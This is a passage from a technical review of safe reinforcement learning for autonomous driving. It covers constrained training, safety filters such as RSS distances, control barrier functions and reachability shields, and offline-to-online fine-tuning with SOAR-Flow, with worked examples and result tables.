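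One choice for F is the discounted sum of all future violations. The earlier car is three metres behind a truck and closing at 5 m/s. If it brakes at 3 m/s² and makes ten decisions a second, it hits the truck by the eighth time step. With a discount of 0.95 per step and a collision that lasts one step, F is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², it never hits the truck and F is zero.

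A reachability function F instead gives the highest value that h will ever reach. If h is minus the gap in metres, the harder-braking car has F = −0.92, because its smallest gap is 0.92 metres. The other car has F = 1.17, the distance by which it would overrun the truck's position. The sum of violations is zero for every safe drive, whether the car narrowly avoids a crash or keeps a wide gap. F is higher for the near miss, so the algorithm can learn about danger from drives without a crash.

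A state-wise constraint also needs a separate penalty weight (Lagrange multiplier) λ(x) for each state. According to Zhang and colleagues, policies trained with a single weight tend to be too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. Since there are infinitely many states, a neural network has to estimate the weights. It may wrongly raise the weights of safe states that resemble dangerous ones. As the policy changes and visits different states, the network's estimates may also become inaccurate for earlier states that are still dangerous.

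Zhang and colleagues stabilise the training by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and by training the network towards a calculated target:

target λ(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where ρ sets the strength of the correction. They report better safety and return than earlier methods. *EigenSafe* (2025) provides a counterexample to the need for separate prices, since a single price grew large enough to enforce its safety constraint.

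No penalty weight can enforce a constraint that is impossible to meet. A car one metre behind the truck and closing at 5 m/s needs 1.56 metres to match its speed, even when braking at 8 m/s². If it can't steer clear either, F stays positive and the target penalty weight rises without limit. The method also assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, but other drivers are unpredictable. If every available action carries some risk of a collision, no policy can guarantee safety. The constraint also covers only starting states that can occur under the training distribution.

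### Long-term and short-term constraints in MetaDrive

In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined a limit on expected cost with a check on the next few states. For the check, they labelled states as safe or unsafe using rules on speed, time to collision and heading, then trained a network to predict whether five consecutive states would all be safe. Each constraint had its own Lagrange multiplier.

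Training used 20 MetaDrive maps, and testing used 20 new ones. The roads had three lanes and moderate traffic, and each block had an 80% chance of containing an accident scene. Each collision or lane departure counted as a cost of 1. The baselines included two standard learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO).

| Method | Drives that reached the destination | Average cost per drive |
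|---|---|---|
| PPO without a constraint | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO with one multiplier | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO with one multiplier | 27% | 1.57 |
| Separate multiplier for each state | 68% | 3.29 |
| Fixed penalty | 73% | 4.29 |
| Long-term and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

The combined method reached the destination far more often than the others. Its cost was only 0.26 lower than TRPO's, a difference much smaller than each method's standard deviation of about 1. That cost still amounted to more than one collision or lane departure per drive.

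A policy could reach its destination without driving safely. In a separate test of sharp left turns, unconstrained PPO and the combined method both arrived in all 50 runs, but the average cost was 3.70 for PPO and 0.12 for the combined method. The fixed-penalty method had a lower cost than the combined method at roundabouts and junctions. Hu and colleagues explain that their more cautious policy sometimes collided with other vehicles while waiting to give way.

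### Forecasting the steps until a violation

A policy may avoid danger more easily if its input includes a warning. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested this idea with a second network that predicts how many steps remain until the next collision or road departure. After each training drive, the algorithm works backwards to label every state with the number of steps to the next violation, up to 60. The network learns to estimate a probability for each of 30 intervals, and the policy receives these probabilities along with its usual observations.

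The researchers trained policies with and without the forecast, using five constrained algorithms: CPO, versions of PPO and TRPO with multipliers, OnCRPO, and P3O. OnCRPO switches between raising return and reducing cost, and P3O adds a penalty to PPO. They trained on 5,000 recorded scenarios from either Waymo or nuPlan and tested on 1,000 others from each dataset, all in MetaDrive. A collision or road departure added 2 to the cost at each time step. The table gives the average cost per scenario, first without the forecast and then with it.

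| Algorithm | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained on nuPlan, tested on Waymo | Trained and tested on nuPlan | Trained on Waymo, tested on nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 / 1.52 | 2.12 / 2.63 | 3.26 / 1.33 | 2.13 / 0.86 |
| PPO with multiplier | 2.03 / 1.54 | 3.49 / 1.45 | 1.57 / 1.15 | 2.85 / 1.61 |
| TRPO with PID multiplier | 1.15 / 1.22 | 2.95 / 5.43 | 2.49 / 5.17 | 9.70 / 3.25 |
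| OnCRPO | 2.61 / 1.60 | 7.61 / 3.81 | 1.56 / 3.52 | 2.50 / 4.56 |
| P3O | 1.96 / 1.25 | 2.22 / 2.68 | 3.24 / 2.75 | 3.23 / 1.79 |

When training and testing used the same dataset, the forecast reduced cost in seven of ten comparisons. Even the lowest cost on Waymo scenarios, 1.15, was about seven times the 0.16 from replaying the human drivers' paths.

The forecast also made CPO less sensitive to sensor noise. When the researchers added random errors to the simulated laser measurements, the cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to over 10, even at fairly low noise levels. With the forecast, it stayed below 3 at every level tested. Random errors differ from those caused by rain or a dirty sensor, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya say tests with more realistic faults are still needed.

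The benefit was less consistent when the dataset changed. The forecast reduced cost for four of the five algorithms when policies moved from Waymo to nuPlan, but for only two when they moved from nuPlan to Waymo. One of those two was PPO with a multiplier, whose cost fell from 3.49 to 1.45 while its route completion fell from 73% to 37%.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that policies trained on Waymo's more varied scenarios transfer better. The costs support this only for policies given the forecast. Without the forecast, training on one dataset and testing on the other raised the average cost across the five algorithms by about 1.7, whichever dataset was used for training. Two datasets are also too few to separate the effect of variety from that of their other differences.

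All five plain algorithms had higher costs on Waymo when trained on nuPlan than when trained on Waymo. OnCRPO's cost rose from 2.61 to 7.61, but it also reached the destination in 90% of scenarios instead of 82%, so a developer who checked only arrivals would have thought it had improved.

A constraint learned in one set of conditions may not hold in another. The multiplier changes the policy only during training, so a deployed car has no mechanism that compares its cost with the limit. The forecast runs in the car, but its network learned from violations in the training scenarios and can be wrong in unfamiliar scenarios. To enforce the limit in new conditions, the developer has to either measure the cost there and resume training or add a safety filter.

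## Safety filters that correct actions before they are carried out

A safety filter runs in the car and checks each action the policy proposes just before the car carries it out, replacing the action if necessary. A constraint in the learning objective, by contrast, affects the car only through the policy that training produces. Because the filter's check doesn't depend on how the policy chose the action, the same filter can protect a well-trained policy, an untrained one or one that is still changing. The check relies on a model of how the car and the surrounding traffic move, and on a definition of a safe state.

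### A safe following distance

Behind another vehicle, the usual definition is that the car must be able to stop without a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this into a formula as part of a set of rules called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS):

d = vr + ½ar² + (v + ar)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the car's speed and w is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The response time r is how long the car takes to start braking, and a is the highest acceleration it might reach in that time. The car can then decelerate at a rate b, and the vehicle ahead can decelerate at a rate B.

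Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 6 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The car covers 10.25 metres before it starts braking and another 36.75 metres as it slows from 21 m/s to a stop, a total of 47 metres. The vehicle ahead stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 22 metres.

### One control step

Suppose the actual gap is 25 metres, which leaves a surplus of three metres. This surplus, written h, is an example of a control barrier function: it is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A filter could simply require h to be at least zero after the next step, but the policy could then use up the whole surplus at once and have to brake sharply afterwards. The discrete control barrier condition limits how fast the surplus shrinks:

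h(next step) ≥ ρ · h(now), where ρ is at least 0 and less than 1

With ρ = 0.9 and ten steps per second, the car must have at least 2.7 metres of surplus left after the next step. One control step then goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s².
2. The filter predicts the state 0.1 seconds later. The car would be travelling at 20.2 m/s, which raises the safe distance to 22.8 metres. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the surplus would be 2.2 metres.
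3. Since 2.2 is less than 2.7, the filter rejects the proposal.
4. It returns the closest acceleration that meets the condition, about 0.7 m/s².
5. The car accelerates at that rate for 0.1 seconds, takes new measurements and starts again.

If h starts at zero or above and every step meets the condition, h never becomes negative. This holds only if the filter predicts the other vehicles' motion correctly, so it cannot assume that they hold their speed. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) uses worst-case assumptions about them instead. Its filter corrects acceleration and turning rate together, and the closest action is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes to the two.

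The action can be a target point instead of an acceleration. In Li and colleagues' experiments with a small uncrewed vehicle, the policy proposes a point to drive towards. If driving there would bring the vehicle too close to an obstacle, the filter searches for a target that leads around the obstacle.

### Planning an escape

A filter that checks only one step ahead can accept an action that makes a later crash certain. In the earlier example of a car three metres behind a truck and closing at 5 m/s, no action can cause a collision in the next 0.1 seconds, but weak braking will cause one soon after. The RSS distance prevents this because it accounts for the whole braking manoeuvre. A filter can compute an escape manoeuvre when no simple formula describes one.

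A predictive filter simulates the next few seconds and accepts an action only if the predicted path ends in a state from which a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop in the lane, can keep the car safe. The car carries out only the first part of the path before the filter plans again. If the filter then finds no acceptable path, the car can finish the previous one and then carry out the backup. One accepted path at the start is therefore enough to keep the car safe from then on, provided the predictions are correct. Li and colleagues use a predictive filter that also applies the barrier condition at every predicted step.

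Safety filters are weakest at predicting what other drivers will do. Reachability analysis replaces a single forecast with the set of all positions that each vehicle could reach, but these sets grow quickly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff limit acceleration and braking to 11.5 m/s². At that limit, a vehicle could be up to 23 metres ahead of or behind its constant-speed position after two seconds, and up to 92 metres after four.

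Wang and Althoff assume that other drivers follow traffic rules, which keeps these sets from filling the road. A vehicle may not reverse, may exceed the speed limit by at most 20%, and must keep a safe distance where the law requires it. When a driver breaks one of these rules, the filter adjusts or drops the matching assumption. The filter therefore guarantees "legal safety", meaning that the car doesn't cause a collision as long as others obey the rules, though another driver can still hit it.

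If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, such as keeping its lane or moving left or right, the filter can test every option. It can remove the unsafe options before the policy chooses, or replace the policy's choice afterward if it is unsafe. Both methods are called shielding. Wang considers removing unsafe options in advance better suited to short lists, because calculating every safe combination of steering and acceleration can be intractable.

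### Why the right settings depend on the road

If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², its braking distance doubles to 73.5 metres and the safe distance rises from 22 metres to about 59. A filter that still assumes 6 m/s² will accept a gap of 22 metres. In the worst case the formula allows for, the car then hits the vehicle ahead at about 15 m/s (53 km/h), even though every action passed the filter.

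If the slippery surface also halves the other vehicle's braking, from 8 to 4 m/s², the safe distance is only 34 metres. But the filter can't safely use this shorter distance, because the other vehicle may have better tyres or be on a drier stretch of road.

The policy therefore no longer has to learn a safe distance for every operating condition, but someone still has to supply the filter with correct braking values for each one. That is easier because the formula has only six inputs and a low value for b is safe on many surfaces. But a low value also makes the filter more cautious than necessary on a dry road. If it always uses 3 m/s², it requires a gap of 59 metres where 22 would be enough, and other drivers will pull into the gap.

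### How model error erodes the barrier

No model predicts a car's motion exactly. Li and colleagues calculate how far prediction errors can push a car beyond the boundary of the safe set. If each step leaves h at most ε lower than the barrier condition requires, then after t steps

h(t) ≥ ρᵗ h(0) − ε(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ)

The paper gives no values, so this example assumes a surplus of five metres, ρ = 0.9 and an error ε of 0.1 metres per step. The guaranteed surplus falls to 1.1 metres after ten steps, or one second, and to zero after 17 steps. It eventually settles at −ε/(1 − ρ), which is one metre below the safe distance. An engineer who knows the size of the error can offset this shortfall by adding a metre to the required gap.

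A higher ρ makes the car approach the boundary more gently but weakens the long-run bound. The same error allows a shortfall of 10 metres at ρ = 0.99, compared with 0.2 metres at ρ = 0.5. A higher ρ also permits slower recovery from an unsafe state. At ρ = 0.99, the car has to make up only 1% of its shortfall per step.

Prediction errors can easily exceed 0.1 metres. For example, if a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² when the model predicts 6 m/s², it will be moving 0.1 m/s faster than predicted after a 0.1-second step. This adds about 0.3 metres to its remaining braking distance.

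The bound also assumes that the filter finds an acceptable action at every step, and in an emergency it may not. Suppose h is the gap minus the difference between the two braking distances, with nothing reserved for response time. If h is zero and the vehicle ahead brakes fully, the car has to brake fully to keep h constant. The first 0.3-metre error makes h negative. The condition then requires the car to regain some distance, but it is already braking as hard as it can. By the time it stops, the shortfall is 6.7 metres, about twice the long-run bound.

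Even without errors, the safety guarantee covers only the moments when the filter checks. If it checks ten times per second, a car moving at 25 m/s travels 2.5 metres between checks.

Li and colleagues' tests show that the assumptions don't always hold. On their small vehicle, a controller built from the same barrier and prediction methods, but without a learned policy, safely completed a bend with two obstacles in 17 of 20 trials. In one failure, it cleared the first obstacle but touched the second. In simulation, the filter was active throughout training, but even the best of their learning methods had a small safety cost.

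### Tests in recorded motorway traffic

Wang and Althoff tested their filter on highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. They divided it into 2,816 scenarios of 40 seconds, removed one vehicle from each and put the simulated car in its place. The policy proposes two seconds of steering and acceleration and replans every 0.4 seconds. The filter calculates where other vehicles could be, removes those areas from the positions the car could reach, and returns the plan closest to the policy's proposal that stays within the remaining space. The plan must also end in a state from which the car can avoid a collision by braking, even if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop.

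During training, the car with the filter never caused a collision or left the road. Without the filter, the car did one or the other in almost every scenario for the first third of training. The filtered policy also learned to reach its destination much sooner.

The calculation took 473 milliseconds on average, longer than the 400 milliseconds between plans. Wang and Althoff say that removing the software's Python interfaces would speed it up. A car needs an answer before every deadline, so the average is not the relevant figure.

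The two researchers also compared this reachability filter with Wang's earlier filter, which uses barrier functions and predicts that vehicles ahead will brake hard in their own lanes. They fed random actions to both filters and varied the planning horizon. The barrier filter caused more accidents as the horizon grew from 0.04 to 4 seconds, while the reachability filter caused none at any horizon. In one example, the lane-based prediction missed a lane change that another driver made within a second. But Wang designed the barrier filter for a single step, so the comparison is weak evidence about barrier functions designed for longer plans.

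### Restoring safety after another driver breaks the rules

Wang's barrier filter turns motorway rules into constraints on steering and acceleration. The car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and it may change lanes only if the gaps ahead and behind in the new lane are large enough. Other constraints cover the speed limit, the edges of the road and tyre grip.

Suppose another driver cuts in and leaves the car ten metres short of the safe distance. By default, the filter requires the car to return to a safe state within one time step of 0.04 seconds, which is impossible here. The filter then relaxes two requirements. The car must still avoid contact with the vehicle behind, but it no longer has to keep a safe distance from it. The filter also drops the one-step deadline and searches for an action that restores safety as quickly as possible without differing too much from the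 action the policy proposed.

Wang trained one policy with the filter and another without it, then tested both on highD scenarios that neither had trained on and in SUMO, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles react:

| Test | Filter | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | No | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.36% |
| highD | Yes | 0% | 0% | 93.22% |
| SUMO | No | 0.89% | 0.04% | 88.01% |
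| SUMO | Yes | 0% | 0% | 68.78% |

No collisions occurred in the highD test set, which contained about 900 scenarios, or ten hours of driving. This shows only that the collision rate is below about one in 300 scenarios, by the rule of three. The policy also depended on the filter, since it crashed in 29% of highD scenarios when Wang switched the filter off.

### Limiting the actions a policy can express

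*SECRM-2D* (Shi, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024) builds the safety condition into the policy's output. Every 0.1 seconds, the software calculates the highest acceleration that keeps a safe distance. The policy returns a number between −3 and 3, where −3 means full braking and 3 means this highest safe acceleration. If the car can brake at 6 m/s² and the highest safe acceleration is 0.7 m/s², an output of 0 means braking at 2.65 m/s². The policy can't output an unsafe acceleration, so the software never has to correct one. A separate shield blocks a lane change if the gap to the new leader or follower is too small.

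Shi and colleagues tested the policy on a simulated loop road with 25 other vehicles, both in normal traffic and with the others braking suddenly. They compared it with two rule-based drivers and with a policy that learned to avoid collisions through penalties in its reward. One rule-based driver followed the IDM car-following rule, and the other, based on the Gipps model, always drove as fast as the safe distance allowed. Each result comes from 30 runs of about eight minutes.

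| Driver | Normal: speed (m/s) | Normal: jerk (m/s³) | Normal: crash rate | Braking: speed (m/s) | Braking: jerk (m/s³) | Braking: crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM with lane changes | 27.48 | 0.87 | 0% | 26.76 | 0.99 | 0% |
| Gipps with lane changes | 32.51 | 1.39 | 0% | 30.51 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Learned with penalties | 28.84 | 1.31 | 3% | 28.11 | 1.20 | 21% |
| SECRM-2D | 32.45 | 0.86 | 0% | 31.73 | 0.89 | 0% |

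Neither rule-based driver crashed, so driving safely on this road did not require learning. The Gipps driver defines a safe distance the same way SECRM-2D does. Learning made the ride smoother at nearly the same speed in normal traffic.

### The assumptions behind the zero crash counts

All three filters used much more favourable settings than the worked example. Wang assumed a response time of zero and equal braking for both vehicles, so at equal speeds the formula counts any gap as safe. Wang and Althoff's version uses a response time of 0.3 seconds, which is shorter than the filter's average computing time, and the formula gives a safe distance of six metres at 20 m/s (72 km/h). SECRM-2D uses 0.1 seconds and adds a margin, typically two metres. If both vehicles can brake equally hard, it settles four metres behind another vehicle at 20 m/s.

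Wang and Althoff also let the car brake at up to 11.5 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of about 1.2. A dry road with a coefficient of 0.8 allows about 7.8 m/s². These settings were valid in the tests because the simulated car could respond and brake that well. The zero crash counts therefore show that the filters work when their settings are correct, but not that the same settings would be safe on a road.

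### Shields that update their model

A filter could start with cautious settings and relax them as the car collects measurements. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) proposes one way to do this. Engineers prepare several candidate models of the environment, each with a controller and a formal proof that the controller is safe if the model is accurate. They can create new candidates through verification-preserving model updates, which change a model, its controller and its proof together. On the road, the car takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and drops a candidate when a measurement contradicts it.

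For example, the car's maximum braking might be 3 m/s² under the first candidate, 5 m/s² under the second and 7 m/s² under the third. At first the car must keep a safe distance of 59 metres, which the lowest value requires. If it then brakes at 5 m/s², that rules out the first candidate, and the safe distance falls to 29 metres. An active version of the algorithm rules out candidates faster by choosing safe actions whose results they predict differently.

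Fulton and Platzer prove that the car stays safe if one of the original candidates is accurate. If the true limit is 2 m/s², none of the three candidates is accurate, and measurements may eliminate them all. The basic algorithm then removes all restrictions, because it allows any action that is safe under every remaining model, and no models remain. A real car would need a separate fallback. The algorithm also never restores a candidate, so if it rules out ice in a valley, the car has no model of ice when it reaches a frozen bridge.

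*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of candidates with bounds on unknown quantities. In one example, a train must stop before a certain point, but its actual acceleration differs from the commanded one by an unknown factor and an unknown offset. The shield assumes the weakest braking that the current bounds allow. Engineers prove offline that the shield is safe for every value within the bounds, and that tightening the bounds never forbids an action that was allowed before.

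Because measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The shield adds up these probabilities and stops updating the bounds when the total reaches a fixed limit. Suppose a car could measure its available braking with a standard error of 0.5 m/s², and the permitted probability of error is one in ten million. If a single measurement reads 6 m/s², the shield subtracts 2.6 m/s² and assumes 3.4 m/s², which gives a safe distance of 50 metres. If 6 m/s² is the average of 100 independent measurements, the shield subtracts only 0.26 m/s², and the safe distance falls to 24 metres.

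The choice of measurements must not depend on their values. Otherwise the learning algorithm could keep only the readings that suggest strong brakes.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated trains, a robot looking for a bridge across a river at night, and an aircraft avoiding another aircraft. The table shows average returns after training and how often the unshielded version crashed during training.

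| Task | Training crashes without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with an adaptive shield | Return with a fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a fixed hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on smooth tracks, noisy sensor | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot crossing a river | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

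Neither the fixed shield nor the adaptive one allowed a crash, and the adaptive shield recovered most of the return that the fixed one lost. The aircraft task is the most similar to road traffic. The shield has to treat the other aircraft as hostile until measurements show that it is following the collision-avoidance rules, after which milder manoeuvres are enough.

Road grip is harder to learn than the train's response. The train's acceleration is a linear function of the command, so its response to gentle braking indicates how well hard braking will work. But a car that brakes gently slows down at almost the same rate on wet and dry roads, and the difference appears only near the limit of grip. For a track whose slope varies, Feng and colleagues assume a limit on how much the slope changes per metre, so a measurement stays useful for some distance. A road can change from dry asphalt to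 ice within a metre, which would make any earlier measurement of grip useless.

The safety budget also has to account for the whole fleet. Most of these experiments allow a failure probability of one in ten million per drive. At 100,000 drives a day, that could mean up to one failure every 100 days on average, even if the model is otherwise correct.

### When no safe action exists

A safety filter can be left with no safe action if another driver makes a mistake or if the car is already in an unsafe state when the filter starts. In 16.5% of the highD scenarios, Wang and Althoff's filter found no safe plan for the car's initial speed and spacing. They removed these scenarios from training, although a car on the road would still have to handle such situations. The starting states came from real vehicles on German motorways, so either the drivers were too close to other vehicles or the filter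 was too strict.

If the filter finds no new plan during a drive, the car continues with the previous one. When that plan runs out, an emergency rule takes over. It brakes fully if the car is too close to the vehicle ahead and otherwise accelerates fully to get away from the vehicle behind. This rule does not guarantee safety. The filter may have missed a safe action, because it speeds up the calculation by using a simplified set of safe states, which covers only about 92% of the original set. A different approach repairs the policy itself so that the car can return to its feasible set.

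### When perception is wrong

A filter checks actions against the perceived positions and speeds of other road users. If perception places the vehicle ahead five metres too far away, a gap that appears three metres longer than required is actually two metres too short. If perception estimates that vehicle's speed at 20 m/s instead of 19, the calculated RSS distance is 2.4 metres too short. The policy usually receives the same wrong information, so the filter isn't an independent check on perception.

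Filters can allow for errors of a known size. Wang and Althoff allow for 0.1 metres in the car's own position and 0.1 m/s in its speed. Fulton and Platzer suggest using several candidate models to represent doubt about what an object is, with the object standing still, moving in a straight line or weaving. But a margin around detected objects does not protect a pedestrian whom the perception system has failed to detect. None of the three driving filters was tested on this problem, because the tests took other vehicles' positions from drone recordings or directly from a simulator.

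### When the filter is too cautious

In SUMO simulations, Wang's filter removed the few collisions but cut the share of runs that reached the destination from 88% to 69%. Penalising the policy for each correction during training raised that share to 82%. The effect was more extreme for the robot at the river, which stayed safe but never crossed because a fixed shield prevented it from updating its estimate of where the bridge was.

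Too much caution can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes for every movement another driver could make may be hit from behind. In Wang and Althoff's test with random actions, 11.5% of the scenarios ended in a collision that they attributed to another vehicle. Random driving and recorded vehicles that can't react probably inflate this figure. Even so, such collisions can happen without violating a filter's guarantee if it covers only crashes that the car causes.

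## Continued learning on the vehicle

A safety filter can protect a car while its policy keeps learning, but it doesn't ensure that the policy improves. A policy pretrained on recordings and then updated with its own experience often gets worse before it gets better. On a road, this early decline matters as much as the final result, because the car drives among other people the whole time.

### Why performance often drops at first

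Recordings show the results of only some actions, so a critic trained offline has to estimate the returns from the rest. If those estimates are too high, the policy learns to choose actions that no recorded driver tried. Many offline methods therefore train the critic to give pessimistic estimates. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for example, lowers the estimates for actions the policy favours and raises them for actions in the recordings.

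The same pessimism causes problems once the car starts learning from its own driving. Suppose the policy's usual action has a true return of 50, but the critic estimates it at 20. The car then tries another action, whose true return is 30. The new data move the critic's estimate for that action towards 30. Once the estimate passes 20, the algorithm changes the policy to choose that action instead. The policy's true return falls from 50 to 30 and recovers only when the critic has also corrected its estimate for the usual action.

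In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) observed this pattern when they fine-tuned a policy trained with CQL to pick up and place objects. The critic's estimates jumped as soon as fine-tuning began, and the policy recovered as the estimates reached the right scale. Their remedy, calibration, stops the algorithm from pushing estimates below the return of a reference policy, usually the behaviour in the recordings. If the recorded drivers earned 35 in the example above, the estimate for the usual action stays at about 35 or higher, and the action worth 30 no longer looks better. An action worth 40 would still look better, so calibration limits the drop but doesn't rule it out.

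The drop in performance can be short. In 24 fine-tuning runs reported in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), performance took a median of 12,000 steps to return to its starting level, and every run recovered within 38,000. A car that makes ten decisions per second would take 20 minutes to complete 12,000 steps and 63 minutes to complete 38,000. The runs did not involve driving, so these times are only a rough guide. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback until performance recovers.

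Other precautions change how fine-tuning begins. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes using the policy to collect new data for a while before changing it, and keeping the offline method's pessimism during fine-tuning. But Nakamoto and colleagues found that this pessimism can slow learning or cause the initial drop. Replacing the old critic with one that starts from scratch often disrupts the policy early on, according to *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), so its method trains the new critic before fine-tuning begins.

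The policy network can also cause the decline. Some methods keep training it to imitate the available data during fine-tuning. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that without the original recordings, the network ends up imitating its own recent behaviour and quickly loses the variety it learned in pretraining. The critic then has too few different actions to learn from. Freezing the part of the policy that had learned the original behaviour substantially improved fine-tuning.

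A safety filter adds another source of error. In the earlier example, the policy proposed accelerating at 2 m/s² and the filter reduced this to 0.7 m/s². If the algorithm credits the resulting safe distance to the proposed action, the policy will propose accelerating at 2 m/s² more often and depend more on the filter.

### How SOAR-Flow learns behind a filter

Li and colleagues' *Beyond Safe Execution* introduces SOAR-Flow, a method that addresses both the critic's errors and the filter's substitutions. Training starts by imitating human demonstrations. On the small ground vehicle, half of the 24 demonstrations passed an obstacle on one side and half on the other, so a network trained to output their average would steer straight at the obstacle.

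A flow policy avoids this by turning random noise into an action. For each recorded action a, the training algorithm draws noise z and picks a point on the line between z and a, (1 − τ)z + τa, where τ is between 0 and 1. It trains the network to output the direction from the noise to the action, a − z. To choose an action, the policy draws new noise and follows the network's directions from τ = 0 to τ = 1. Depending on the noise, the vehicle passes on the left or the right.

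The vehicle then drives with the filter on. For each decision, the software stores the action the policy proposed, whether the filter corrected it, the action the vehicle carried out, and the result. The critic credits the result to the action carried out, and its estimates of what will happen next account for the filter checking the next action. These estimates therefore describe the policy and the filter together, so a state can get a high value even if the policy needs the filter to get through it safely.

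SOAR-Flow calibrates the critic against the return recorded from each moment to the end of the drive. In *Cal-QL*, the downward pressure on an estimate switches off abruptly at the reference value. SOAR-Flow makes the change gradual. Its critic predicts both an average return Q and a standard deviation σ, and the strength of the pressure is

Φ((Q − b) / σ)

where b is the recorded return and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If b is 35 and σ is 5, the pressure has 98% of its full strength at Q = 45, 50% at Q = 35 and 2% at Q = 25. The algorithm gradually reduces the weight of the whole calibration term as training continues.

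When the filter leaves a decision uncorrected, the policy moves towards actions with higher estimated returns. When the filter corrects one, the policy trains to produce the filter's action from the same noise that led to the rejected action. Training reuses the noise because correcting a left-hand pass should not change how the policy passes on the right.

Copying corrections doesn't teach the policy to avoid needing them. A vehicle that approaches an obstacle too fast may need five corrections in a row, although slowing down a second earlier would have prevented them all. Another network therefore predicts future corrections as

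P = (1 − γ)(ι₀ + γι₁ + γ²ι₂ + …)

where ι is 1 for a corrected decision and 0 otherwise. P is 0 if the filter never intervenes and 1 if it corrects every decision. With γ = 0.9, five corrections that start ten steps from now give P = 0.14. The training objective penalises actions with a high P, which favours slowing down earlier.

The filter's corrections are safe but not always the best way to drive, because the filter plans only a short distance ahead. SOAR-Flow therefore reduces the weight of both the corrections and the penalty as the average P falls. Li and colleagues prove that this weight fades to zero if the predicted corrections do, but they don't prove that the predicted corrections will fade or that the policy will improve.

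### Results in simulation

Li and colleagues tested SOAR-Flow in MetaDrive, where a numerical seed determines each scenario's road layout and obstacles. They recorded a conventional controller driving ten scenarios for the policy to imitate. They then trained the policy on 20 other scenarios for a million steps, and repeated this training five times. They measured safe success, defined as arriving without a collision, road departure or other safety violation. For this test, they switched off the filter but kept the controller that tracks the policy's target points.

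| Method | Return | Safe success without the filter | Decisions corrected with the filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller | 350.0 | 100% | – |
| Imitation only | 309.1 | 70% | 3.33% |
| Cal-QL | 335.9 | 88% | 5.25% |
| Gaussian-DSAC | 343.5 | 96% | 2.68% |
| Flow policy, values alone | 278.2 | 42% | 37.11% |
| SOAR-Flow without learning from corrections | 335.8 | 86.4% | 4.98% |
| SOAR-Flow without predicting corrections | 341.6 | 91.6% | 1.98% |
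| SOAR-Flow without calibration | 338.0 | 92% | 2.50% |
| SOAR-Flow | 352.3 | 100% | 0.72% |

Gaussian-DSAC is a version of distributional soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm whose critic also predicts an average return and its spread.

Fine-tuning worsened the policy that learned from value estimates alone, even though a filter checked its actions throughout. After a million steps, it completed fewer drives safely than the imitation policy it started from, and the filter had to correct more than a third of its decisions. With Cal-QL, safe success rose from 70% to 88%, but the correction rate also rose, from 3.33% to 5.25%. A developer therefore needs both the safe success rate and the correction rate to tell whether a policy is becoming less dependent on its filter.

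In the same comparison, removing any one of the three parts of SOAR-Flow made the policy worse, and removing the corrections did the most harm. Smoothing the calibration made less difference. A version that used only the critic's average return reached 98% safe success and a correction rate of 1.20%.

SOAR-Flow's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the existing fixed controller also had a safe success rate of 100% in these scenarios without any learning. After a million steps of learning, SOAR-Flow's return was only 2.3 points higher than the controller's, a difference of about one standard deviation of SOAR-Flow's results.

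Fine-tuning and evaluation also used the same 20 scenarios, so the rise from 70% to 100% shows that the policy learned to drive those 20 roads, but not how well it would drive others. In earlier MetaDrive experiments, policies trained on few maps did much worse on new maps than on the ones they had trained on.

### Results on the ground vehicle

On the ground vehicle, the policy first imitated the 24 human demonstrations and then kept learning on two tasks. In one, an obstacle blocked one of the two demonstrated ways past. In the other, the vehicle had to drive a figure of eight around two obstacles, finishing one turn in a position to start the next. Li and colleagues then froze the policy and tested it on a layout it had not practised, a 90-degree bend with two obstacles. Each safe-success percentage comes from 20 trials, and the learned policies drove without the filter.

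| Method | One side blocked | Figure of eight | New bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Imitation only | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| Gaussian-DSAC | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| SOAR-Flow | 100% | 100% | 95% |

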